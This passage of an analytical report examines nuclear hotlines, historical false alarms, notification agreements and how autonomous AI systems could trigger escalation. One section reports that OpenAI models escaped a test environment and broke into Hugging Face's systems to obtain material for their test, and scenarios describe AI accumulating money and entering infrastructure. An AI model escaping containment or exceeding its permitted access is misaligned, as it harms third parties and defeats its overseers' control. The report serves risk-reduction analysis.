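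Ruhl argues that a line could be worth having even if it almost never made a difference. He imagines a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with four in five wars staying limited and killing a million people, and one in five escalating and killing a billion. If a line that could survive the first explosions stopped one in a thousand of the wars that would otherwise escalate, the chance of escalation in a war would fall from 20% to 19.98%. That would save about 2,000 lives a year on average (1% × 0.02% × roughly a billion).

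The result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured. If a line made leaders slightly bolder, and one more war in 5,000 grew out of control as a result, the same calculation would give 2,000 extra deaths a year. Ruhl acknowledges that the evidence doesn't establish whether hotlines reduce or increase the risk of escalation. Before spending much on new equipment, he would therefore pay for research and for unofficial talks on why China doesn't answer.

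## Accidents and false alarms caused by machines

Most of the crises in which leaders used or refused a communication line began with actions people had ordered, but machines have also caused scares between nuclear-armed states. Sometimes a warning system reported missiles that did not exist, and the country that owned it could check the report against its other sensors. A real weapon launched by mistake is a harder problem, because the country it hits can track it perfectly and still not know why it was launched.

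### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the alarm to test software that simulated such an attack and had entered the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that the picture looked just like an all-out attack. It appeared at several command centres, so it did not look like a local fault.

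Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). After six minutes, satellite data had failed to confirm the attack. According to a later National Security Archive collection, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD took eight minutes to assess the warning. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning was probably false almost from the start. They may have guessed the cause, since NORAD had already requested money for a separate test computer and not received it.

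The next year's false alarm had a simpler cause, a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts filler messages to show that the circuits worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events of that night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

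| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | A screen at Strategic Air Command shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The duty controller there orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
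| 2:37 | A Pentagon screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a conference of the command posts |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

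Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts for the Armed Services Committee and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed between posts.

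Only the sensor check would have helped in 1979, when the false attack was coherent and appeared in several places. Software that merges many sources into one assessment could easily produce similarly coherent errors, because it is designed to make the picture consistent. If the same software also interpreted the sensor data, even the sensor check would be weaker.

The senators thought the system had worked, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig, however, finds no good reason why it took half an hour to end an alarm that nobody believed. He suspects that the officers kept following their checklists because no item allowed them to say they distrusted the machine. If an AI program had generated the display, calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, since NORAD might not have known how the program reached its answer.

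The events of 6 June support him. NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. Although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft, and took 17 minutes to end the alert. Afterwards, NORAD changed the format of the filler message, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

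Duty officers were used to doubting alarms. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference. One of these, in March 1980, concerned real Soviet missiles on a training flight. According to a White House document in the National Security Archive, the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and the conference ended five minutes later when trackers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Advance notice of the launch might have made the conference unnecessary.

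### What Moscow could see

The hotline was working in 1979, when Carter used it to object to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to History.com's *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War*. But there is no sign that Washington used it to explain the November alarm. Five days after the alarm, Brezhnev complained through his ambassador that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that America's top leaders had not known about the warning especially worried him.

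The United States did not reply to Brezhnev's message until 4 December, when a State Department official handed a Soviet diplomat a text calling it "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisting that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet policy, had thought the draft "gratuitously insulting". The Soviet government answered that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern". NORAD had resolved the alarm in minutes, but the two governments quarrelled over it for five weeks. A short factual note on the first day might have prevented the dispute.

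After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to fly might start their own alert. A Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the congressional auditors at GAO, concluded that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", whereas Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. Both judgements can be true, because bomber engines can be shut down again, but a rival may not know that anyone intends to do so.

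A message during the alarm would therefore have been most useful for explaining America's own movements. By about 2:40 on 3 June, the command posts were convinced that the data were false, and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off at 2:51. In those eleven minutes, operators might have sent a prepared text saying that a suspected computer fault had triggered a precautionary alert. Moscow could then have watched to see whether the bombers stayed on the ground.

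### Soviet and Russian alarms

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning bunker, later said he refused to pass the alert on, according to the Arms Control Association. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time tuning it, and says it had entered service before it was fully ready. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

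Petrov sensibly reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles than the system reported, but an attacker might fire a few first to destroy command centres. His distrust of the software is also hard to reproduce, because an officer who receives a finished AI system from a contractor may not know where it tends to fail.

Asking Washington whether it had launched an attack would probably have told Moscow little. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension in which the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Washington would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one, and asking would have revealed that Soviet satellites were unreliable. The radar could check the warning almost as quickly, without the risk of a false denial. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war, as popular accounts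 often claim, because Soviet planners relied mainly on retaliating with forces that survived a first strike.

Before launching a research rocket from Norway in January 1995 to study the northern lights, American and Norwegian scientists notified thirty countries, including Russia. But nobody passed the notice to the Russian radar technicians, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) reports that on 25 January, officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile, similar in altitude and range to the American Trident, a submarine-launched missile.

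The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Observers soon worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the Nuclear Museum thinks Yeltsin could probably see from satellite data that no wider attack was under way. The next day, Yeltsin told the press that he had used the briefcase and followed the rocket's entire path. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions that claim. A better line between capitals would not have fixed the fault, which was in communication between a Russian office and a Russian radar station.

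### The missile India did not mean to fire

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it for the few minutes it was over Pakistani territory before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's radars had worked properly, so checking them against other sensors could only confirm that the missile was real.

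The missile was alone and unarmed, which was reason to doubt that this was an attack. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something seemed wrong. But only India could say whether more missiles might follow, and it apparently did not use the line between the two armies' directors of military operations. Pakistan's military publicly described the crash on 10 March. India acknowledged the launch a day later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

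India could have called Pakistan in the first few minutes to say that the launch was an accident and that Indian crews were shutting down the other launchers. Pakistan could have checked the second claim by watching for another missile.

| Event | Time to settle | Line to the other side | Known use of the line | What a timely, authentic message could have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 1979 | 6 to 8 minutes | Washington–Moscow hotline | None | Why American aircraft had taken off |
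| US, June 1980 | Minutes to judge; 33 and 17 minutes to end the alerts | Washington–Moscow hotline | None | Why bomber crews had started their engines |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Minutes | Washington–Moscow hotline | None | A denial, worth less than the radar data |
| Russia, 1995 | Minutes | Hotline and Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with the US | None | The rocket's purpose and path, if it had reached the radar crew |
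| Pakistan, 2022 | Two days until India explained | India–Pakistan military line | Apparently none | That nobody had ordered the launch and no more would follow |

India's explanation also changed. It
took two days to attribute the launch of a single missile by one of its own units to a "technical malfunction". In August 2022 it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found that they had departed from standard procedures, so the first explanation was at best incomplete.

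### An intrusion without an owner

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test, and no person had directed the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed an intrusion into its systems to an autonomous AI agent but did not name the agent's owner, which the company could not identify. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

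A government in the same position could easily have suspected a foreign state. The intruder was skilled and exploited flaws that nobody had publicly reported, which intelligence services are known for collecting. Evidence that an AI agent carried out the intrusion would not rule out a rival state, because a state can deploy such an agent deliberately.

Suspicion that an accident was deliberate would be stronger in a crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on a conflict over Taiwan in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. In the exercise, cyber attacks disrupted American ports for three to five days. *Red Kraken* warns that such a disruption would occupy senior officials while they worked out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or beginning an attack. A runaway program would be another possible cause, and it would leave much the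 same evidence. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, adds that jamming and similar attacks are reversible and hard to trace, so a state might use them to probe a rival during a crisis. A leader who expects such probes will tend to mistake an accident for one.

### Explaining an event one does not yet understand

In the example of states A and B, A's leader knew what the defensive program had done. In practice, that knowledge might take days to reach him:

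1. A's staff have to connect B's lost radar data with something that happened on their own network.
2. Engineers have to find out whether the program worked as designed, malfunctioned, or was under an intruder's control.
3. They have to check whether it is still acting somewhere else.
4. Someone with authority has to agree to tell a rival.

OpenAI needed five days to account for the incident, in peacetime and with a public notice from Hugging Face to work from. Its account of how the models got in still differed from Hugging Face's, and it said its investigation was continuing, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports. In September, researchers traced related activity back to May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). If OpenAI had assured others in July that the activity began that month, it would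 have been honestly mistaken.

The Record also notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. A might likewise need B's data to recognise its own program. B would be reluctant to share that data, because it would show a rival how B's warning network is connected.

Until A knows more, it can only describe the cause as "under investigation", but its leader can be more definite about what he ordered, what A's nuclear forces are doing and when he will report again. "I did not order this" can stay true even if A's program turns out to be responsible, but if he says "We did not do this" and is wrong, B could take an honest mistake for a lie.

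If A claims more certainty than it has, B could become more likely to mistake a second accident for an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose A's message has left B 64% sure that the loss of a relay was an accident. An hour later, a second relay fails. B thinks there is a 50% chance that a deliberate attacker would do this. If A had said that it had found and stopped the program responsible, B might put the chance of a second accident at only 2%, and its confidence that the first loss was an accident would fall to 7%. If A had said that it was still investigating and that other computers might be at risk, B might put the chance of a second accident at 15%, and its confidence would fall only to 35%.

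An attacker could give the same warning as cover for the next strike. A can make its warning more believable by naming the computers at risk. An honest state would want B to disconnect them, but naming them would give away an attacker's targets.

Jiang proposes a US-China crisis mechanism for emergencies involving uncrewed equipment and space assets, perhaps modelled on international civil aviation's procedures for investigating accidents. Air crash investigators normally publish basic facts long before they determine the cause. Their work takes weeks, which is too slow for the first hour of a crisis, but an agreed investigation could give B's leader a reason to wait that he could defend to his generals.

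### Only survivable errors are on record

Five false alarms in this account (November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, 1983 and 1995) ended without a war, but this is weak evidence about how dangerous each one was. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of war, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of all five ending safely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The historical record may also be skewed towards safe outcomes, because a large nuclear war might have left no historians to record the false alarm that led to it.

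The list is also incomplete. NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three cases a year. The public did not learn for decades that a brief false alert on 28 May 1980 had preceded the two in June. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring in the American system. Much less is known about false alarms in the Soviet Union and other nuclear-armed states. Incidents can also be exaggerated, since a near-disaster makes a better story. In a famous account, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president in November 1979 to report an all-out attack, but there is now doubt about whether it happened that way.

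The alarms also came at relatively safe times. Even in 1983, when tension was high, the two sides' forces were not fighting. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, because officers would have been more ready to believe their screens. Hugging Face had time to go to law enforcement and wait five days for an answer. No public case shows what officers at a missile-warning centre would do if a rival's program disabled their equipment during a crisis and the rival could not yet explain why.

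## De-escalation steps that need a trusted line

The 1971 Accidents Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers signs of interference with either side's missile-warning systems or the communications that serve them. If such interference could lead to nuclear war, the government that detects it must tell the other at once. Had A and B signed the same agreement, B would have to report the loss of its relay before it knew whether A was responsible. This would save time, because A might not yet know that its program had done anything.

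Treaties and proposals describe several other messages that could calm a crisis. These messages differ in who can send them, how quickly they must arrive, and how much the receiver can verify independently.

### Notice of an accident

The 1971 agreement also requires a government to notify the other side immediately after an incident that might detonate one of its nuclear weapons, and to try to make the weapon harmless. The two governments agreed to send urgent notices mainly over the hotline. These duties would not cover a cyber-defence program or a stray cruise missile with no nuclear warhead. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side may inform the other or ask for information, but it doesn't have to.

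Each government also decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. The agreement was in force during the false alarm of November 1979, but NORAD's officers doubted the warning almost from the start, so Washington could have concluded that it had nothing to report to Moscow. A duty to report visible events, such as an unplanned bomber alert, would have left less room for that judgement.

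In his reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, former US under secretary of defense Colin Kahl suggests that Washington and Beijing define accidental and intentional disruption in the same way, and agree on standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects. Officers could then send short coded texts. Sisson's list of causes separates errors that engineers can identify from errors they can't. A code for the second kind would be useful because officers on the side whose system malfunctioned could honestly send it within minutes.

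An official below the president can send the notice. On 11 September 2001, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent the message telling Moscow that the American alert was not directed at Russia. An official at that level can often act sooner than a leader, though the receiver may wonder how much he knows about what the military is doing. B could look for further attacks and watch A's forces, but it would have no independent way to check what A's leader had ordered.

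### Advance notice of a launch or exercise

Advance notice is easier to check. Under the 1971 agreement, each side had to announce launches of missiles that would fly beyond its territory toward the other. The Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of 1988 covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it is heading. The launching state must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require another one.

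B can compare the notice with what its satellites and radars detect. A missile fits the notice if it rises from the announced area and heads for the announced stretch of ocean. B therefore doesn't have to trust A very much, but it does need proof that A sent the notice, because a forged one might persuade B's officers to dismiss a real attack from the same area.

Washington and Moscow send these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the idea from 1983, wanted the centres to also watch for possible nuclear incidents and discuss nuclear doctrine. The Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role, according to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite. The September 1987 agreement created centres that mainly pass on the notices other agreements require. In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the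 Soviet Union.

The narrow role turned out to be an advantage because governments settle the occasion and format of each notice when they negotiate an agreement, so staff don't need new approval from their superiors each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as effectively pre-authorised. They would like Britain, France and China to set up similar centres, and hope that routine traffic would make Beijing more comfortable with communication that its leaders don't constantly supervise. The centres could also use a special crisis notice, which the receiving system would flag as urgent.

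Pre-authorising messages might avoid some of the delay that has kept Chinese officers from answering American calls. China already has an agreement with Russia on launch notices, so its officials know the idea. But leaders can only pre-authorise messages about events they have anticipated, and someone in Beijing would still have to approve the crisis notice.

Where a warning is sent also matters. Norway told Russia's foreign ministry about its 1995 research rocket, but the warning never reached the radar crew. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian centre, which belongs to the defence ministry.

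Russia used its centre to send an unusual warning on 21 November 2024, before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the centre had automatically warned Washington 30 minutes before the launch, although Russia had no obligation to do so. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a warning shortly beforehand. Russia described the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, a type that the 1988 agreement doesn't cover.

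The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads. American satellites could detect the launch and radars could track the missile, but neither could show before impact whether this one carried a nuclear warhead. During the few minutes of flight, Washington had to rely on Moscow's word and on its own judgement of what Moscow wanted.

Vladimir Putin said the strike was a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against Russia. Russia's advance notice reduced the risk of a nuclear misunderstanding but did not make the strike less threatening. Beijing's objection to American hotlines, that they encourage risk-taking as a seatbelt might encourage speeding, applies here too.

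Exercises can also look like preparations for war. Under a 1989 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. Kahl proposes that the United States and China announce exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, and share safety lessons afterwards. A rival could confirm that such an exercise took place, but not what the software did. Kahl points out that it is very hard to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI at all.

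### What survives New START

New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. The treaty had required frequent notices about the movement, conversion and destruction of long-range missiles and bombers. In 2022, the American centre sent 1,182 of these notices and received 891, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Most of this traffic stopped in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in February and the United States, which had continued to send its own notices voluntarily, stopped in June.

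Several other agreements between Washington and Moscow don't depend on New START, so its expiry did not end them.

| Agreement | Notices it still requires |
|---|---|
| Accidents Agreement, 1971 | Nuclear accidents, unidentified objects on warning systems, and interference with those systems |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Activities that endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead |
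| Treaties on underground nuclear explosions, 1974 and 1976 | Routine notices, eight in each direction in 2022 |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, at least 24 hours ahead |
| Strategic exercises agreement, 1989 | One major bomber exercise a year, 14 days ahead |

The launch notices matter most for preventing a false alarm, and both governments had committed to continuing them when Gottemoeller and Zhukov wrote. The lost notices were less urgent, but they showed each side the other's normal activity. An officer who sees missile launchers leaving a Russian base now has less to compare that movement with. Outsiders can't easily check whether either government sends every notice it still owes.

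### A question about an unexplained act

A question needs authentication, but the receiver doesn't have to decide whether it is true. If B's government had approved this kind of message in advance, B's duty officer could send A the time and location of the lost relay within a minute or two, and A's engineers would know where to look. B would still have to decide whether to believe A's reply.

Asking the other side a question can reveal secrets. When an American report wrongly linked a Chinese ship to nuclear weapons, the analyst had used secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to CNN reporting relayed by Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Asking Beijing about the cargo might have shown that the United States was intercepting Chinese communications. Washington could perhaps have asked for an inspection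 at the next port without explaining why.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a real malfunction from a hostile act. Separately, he suggests that militaries keep detailed logs of AI errors. If A showed B such a log, B would wonder whether A had rewritten it.

Cryptography could partly solve this. A computer can reduce a log to a short fingerprint, called a hash, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the log. Suppose A sent B a hash of its program's log every minute. If A used a suitable method, B would learn nothing useful about the log's contents. After an incident, A could disclose the relevant minutes, and B could check them against the hashes it already had. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since A sent the hash, but not that the log was accurate, because a deliberate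 attacker could have entered false data during the attack. A would also have to reveal something about how its defences work.

### A statement of a redline

B should state its redline to A long before a crisis, since A's engineers may need weeks to change what a program is allowed to do. A leader or senior minister would have to approve the statement. The authenticated line can prove who sent it, but A can't check whether B would respond as threatened. But if A doesn't want to cross the redline, knowing where it is may be enough.

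Reuters reported in September 2026 that Tianjiao Jiang's proposals for the United States and China include two such redlines: AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons, and never autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. In his paper, Jiang suggests that the two countries promise not to attack the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command networks, including by secretly corrupting their data.

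Some computers in these networks also have civilian or conventional military uses, so Jiang wants the two governments to explore how to identify which ones to avoid. B's relay is an example, though B might prefer not to reveal its importance.

A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities is a precedent for protecting command systems. In it, the American and Soviet governments promised that their forces would not interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment. They had peacetime encounters in mind, and the wording might not cover a program that only interrupts data.

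Short lists are also easier to follow. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's, advises both governments to state their redlines clearly and avoid continually expanding them. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Sun suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflicts down into steps so that the two sides can identify specific uses to rule out.

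### Pausing or recalling autonomous systems

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments told their commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Their naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and the navies agreed to meet every year to review the rules. Much of this doesn't need a crisis line, because ships announce dangerous exercises through ordinary radio warnings to mariners, and each crew can see whether the other ship keeps its distance.

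*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an autonomous incidents agreement on this model. It would create a forum for sharing information about deployments of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

The comparison works best if the rules concern visible conduct. An uncrewed boat that keeps its distance and gives the right signal complies whether a person or a machine-learning model is steering it, so nobody has to inspect the software. Cyber defence is a harder case because a rival can see little of it, and both sides want to keep their operations secret.

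A message announcing a pause should name the systems, the area and the start and end times. The systems' commander could authorise the pause within minutes. B could watch A's boats stop but couldn't tell whether a program had stopped permanently or was only waiting.

Christian Ruhl, who proposed the text-only link with China, has also argued for a hotline for AI incidents. In one of his scenarios, an American autonomous system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell China that the system's behavior was unintended. If the Americans have also lost contact with the system, they can't recall it and could only tell China where it was, what weapons it carried and whether they would object if China disabled it.

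Engineers could reduce this risk by programming the system to stop or return home whenever it loses contact. Jiang wants the two governments to discuss kill switches, but a switch that depends on a radio signal wouldn't work after contact is lost. China would also need to know about the programmed behaviour beforehand, or it might mistake a drone's return flight for an attack.

In Ruhl's other scenario, a civilian AI system from a third country starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China finds out and wants to warn the United States. The United States could authenticate the warning but would still have to investigate for itself, because China would have no authority over the system and perhaps only partial knowledge of it. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, which could carry the same warning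 but would have the same limitation.

### A stand-down and a ceasefire

In a matched stand-down, both sides lower their alert in agreed stages. Their leaders would have to approve the schedule, which might take hours to negotiate. Satellites could show whether bombers had returned to their usual places, but a missile in its silo may look the same at any level of alert.

One side can sometimes show restraint without negotiating. When Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special duty regime" in 2022, the United States postponed a missile test and left its own alert level unchanged, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov recount. Washington gave up little by doing this, so it didn't need a promise from Moscow first. A full stand-down would leave each side more exposed. If each also had programs inside the other's networks, neither could confirm that the other had switched its programs off. The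 early stages of a stand-down should therefore consist of steps that both sides can see.

A ceasefire needs a single start time. When the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations agreed to a ceasefire by phone in May 2025, they had 85 minutes from the start of the call to get the order to their forces. An authenticated line is especially important for this step because a forger who gave the two armies different times could leave one of them exposed. Once the ceasefire starts, each army can see whether the other has stopped shooting.

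Autonomous weapons complicate this. Some may be in the air and out of contact at the agreed time, and a program in an enemy network may keep running after the fighting stops. The commanders should tell each other about any systems they can't recall. Otherwise, each may treat the other's remaining systems as a violation.

### When authentication is enough

| Step | Message | Who authorises it | When it must arrive | What the receiver can check | Is authentication enough? |
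|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an accident | What happened, what is still unknown, and when the next report will come | A senior official, or duty staff for a prepared text | Within minutes | Further attacks and troop movements, but not what the leader ordered | No |
| Advance notice of a launch or exercise | Date and area, and for a missile where it will land | Duty staff, under standing authority | 24 hours ahead for a long-range missile; 14 days for a bomber exercise | The launch site and path, but not the warhead or software | Usually, because the event itself confirms most of the notice |
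| Question about an unexplained act | Time, place and effect of the event | A duty officer, if the rules allow | Within minutes | The details, against its own logs | Yes for the question, no for the reply |
| Statement of a redline | Which systems or acts are off limits | A leader or senior minister | Weeks or more before a crisis | The sender's past conduct, but not its resolve | Only if the receiver has no wish to cross the redline |
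| Pause or recall of autonomous systems | Which systems, where, and for how long | The commander in charge of them | Within minutes | Boats and aircraft, but not software | No |
| Matched stand-down | A schedule of stages | Both leaders | Within hours | Aircraft and ships, some missiles, but not software | No |
| Ceasefire with a start time | One time, the area, and weapons beyond recall | The commanders, with their leaders' approval | Long enough beforehand to reach every unit | Whether the shooting stops | Yes to set the time, no to keep the ceasefire going |

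An authentic message is often enough to arrange something both sides will soon see for themselves, but not when the sender asks the receiver to accept a claim about intentions or software.

### Jiang's scenario, minute by minute

The timings below are hypothetical and based on Jiang's scenario, in which a rival mistakes an automatic defensive response for an attack. In this version, B also has a defensive program that can strike back without a human order, and a message takes ten minutes to write, send, translate and read.

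| Time | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A program detects an intrusion and traces it to a relay computer abroad | |
| 2 seconds | The program disables the relay | Radar data stop arriving |
| 5 seconds | | Warning software reports an attack on nuclear command |
| 30 seconds | Military computers start to fail | A defensive program disables the computers it blames |
| 2 minutes | A duty officer notices the failures | A duty officer reads the warning |
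| 5 minutes | Staff report an attack by B | The leader joins an emergency conference |
| 10 minutes | Engineers connect their own program with B's action | Generals present options for retaliation |
| 14 minutes | An official approves a message to B | The conference continues |
| 24 minutes | | The leader reads the message |

A's message arrives more than 23 minutes after B's program struck back. Even an instant connection wouldn't have helped, because nobody in either country knew about the problem at the 30-second mark. The message can still influence what B's generals do next, if their leader is willing to wait for it.

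B's automatic response also makes A less likely to send the message. A's officials first learn of the incident when B attacks their computers, and some will object to apologising to B. It is also optimistic to assume that A's engineers find the cause in ten minutes, since OpenAI needed five days to account for the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, Reuters reported. This rule could prevent the first step. If A's program had waited for an officer to approve the attack, he might have checked what the relay was for.

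But A didn't know that the relay was part of B's nuclear command. A program that waits for permission only when it recognises a nuclear command system would have gone ahead. A simpler rule would let the program block hostile traffic on A's own network at once but require a person's approval before it disabled any computer abroad. This would sometimes give a real intruder more time, because blocking traffic at home leaves the intruder's own machines running.

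The two sides would also have to agree on what human control means. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the same words could justify different levels of automation. Both sides could sign Sisson's rule, but A might say that a person was in control because an officer approved the program's instructions last year, while B might require a person to approve each attack.

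If B also followed the location rule, its program wouldn't disable A's computers at 30 seconds. A's officials would then have to explain their own side's mistake, but they wouldn't also have to decide how to respond to an attack.

A malfunctioning program might disable the relay despite the rules. To prepare for this, A could have a separate monitor alert a duty officer whenever the program affects a computer abroad. Suppose the officer reads the alert after two minutes and has standing authority to send a coded text with the relay's address, the time and a promise to report again within half an hour. He sends it at four minutes, and B's officer reads it at five, just as B's leader joins the conference. This is 19 minutes earlier than in the original scenario. B learns from the text which computer to examine and when to expect more information, although the text doesn't prove that the action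 was a mistake.

A computer could send such a text even sooner, without waiting for an officer, and B's program might then automatically withhold its response. But an attacker who controlled A's system could send the same text to keep B's defences switched off, and nobody in either country would have judged whether the text made sense. It seems safer to have the computer prepare the text and a person send it.

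B can also give itself time by deciding in advance not to retaliate over lost radar data in the first 30 minutes if there is no sign of missiles. Its staff could use that time to switch to backup links, compare the warning with satellite data and read A's message. The delay would end if satellites detected missiles or if B lost its satellites as well.

An attacker who knew about the delay could use it to do more damage, so B should apply the delay only to retaliation and let its staff disconnect and repair their own computers immediately. B might tell A that the delay exists without saying how long it lasts. A would then have less reason to fear a sudden strike, and an attacker couldn't plan around an exact deadline.

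Only some of these rules would need agreements. B can adopt a delay on its own, and A can likewise add an alert for its duty officer. Agreements would mostly be voluntary, at least at first. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the planned US-China dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification, and therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

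B couldn't inspect A's program to make sure that it waited for a person. B might catch an obvious violation, such as an attack two seconds after an intrusion, because no person could have decided that quickly. B would learn much less from a response that came after five minutes. Sun warns that the human role in many systems amounts to little more than formal approval, so an officer might have thought carefully about the response or approved whatever the machine suggested.

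## Experiments and wargames with people on trust in machines

B's leader will have a warning from a machine before any message arrives from A. The message's effect depends partly on how much he trusts the machine. Automation bias would make him accept the warning despite good evidence against it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. Two governments with the same software could make opposite errors, and each could misjudge which error the other tends to make.

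### How trust changes a warning and a denial

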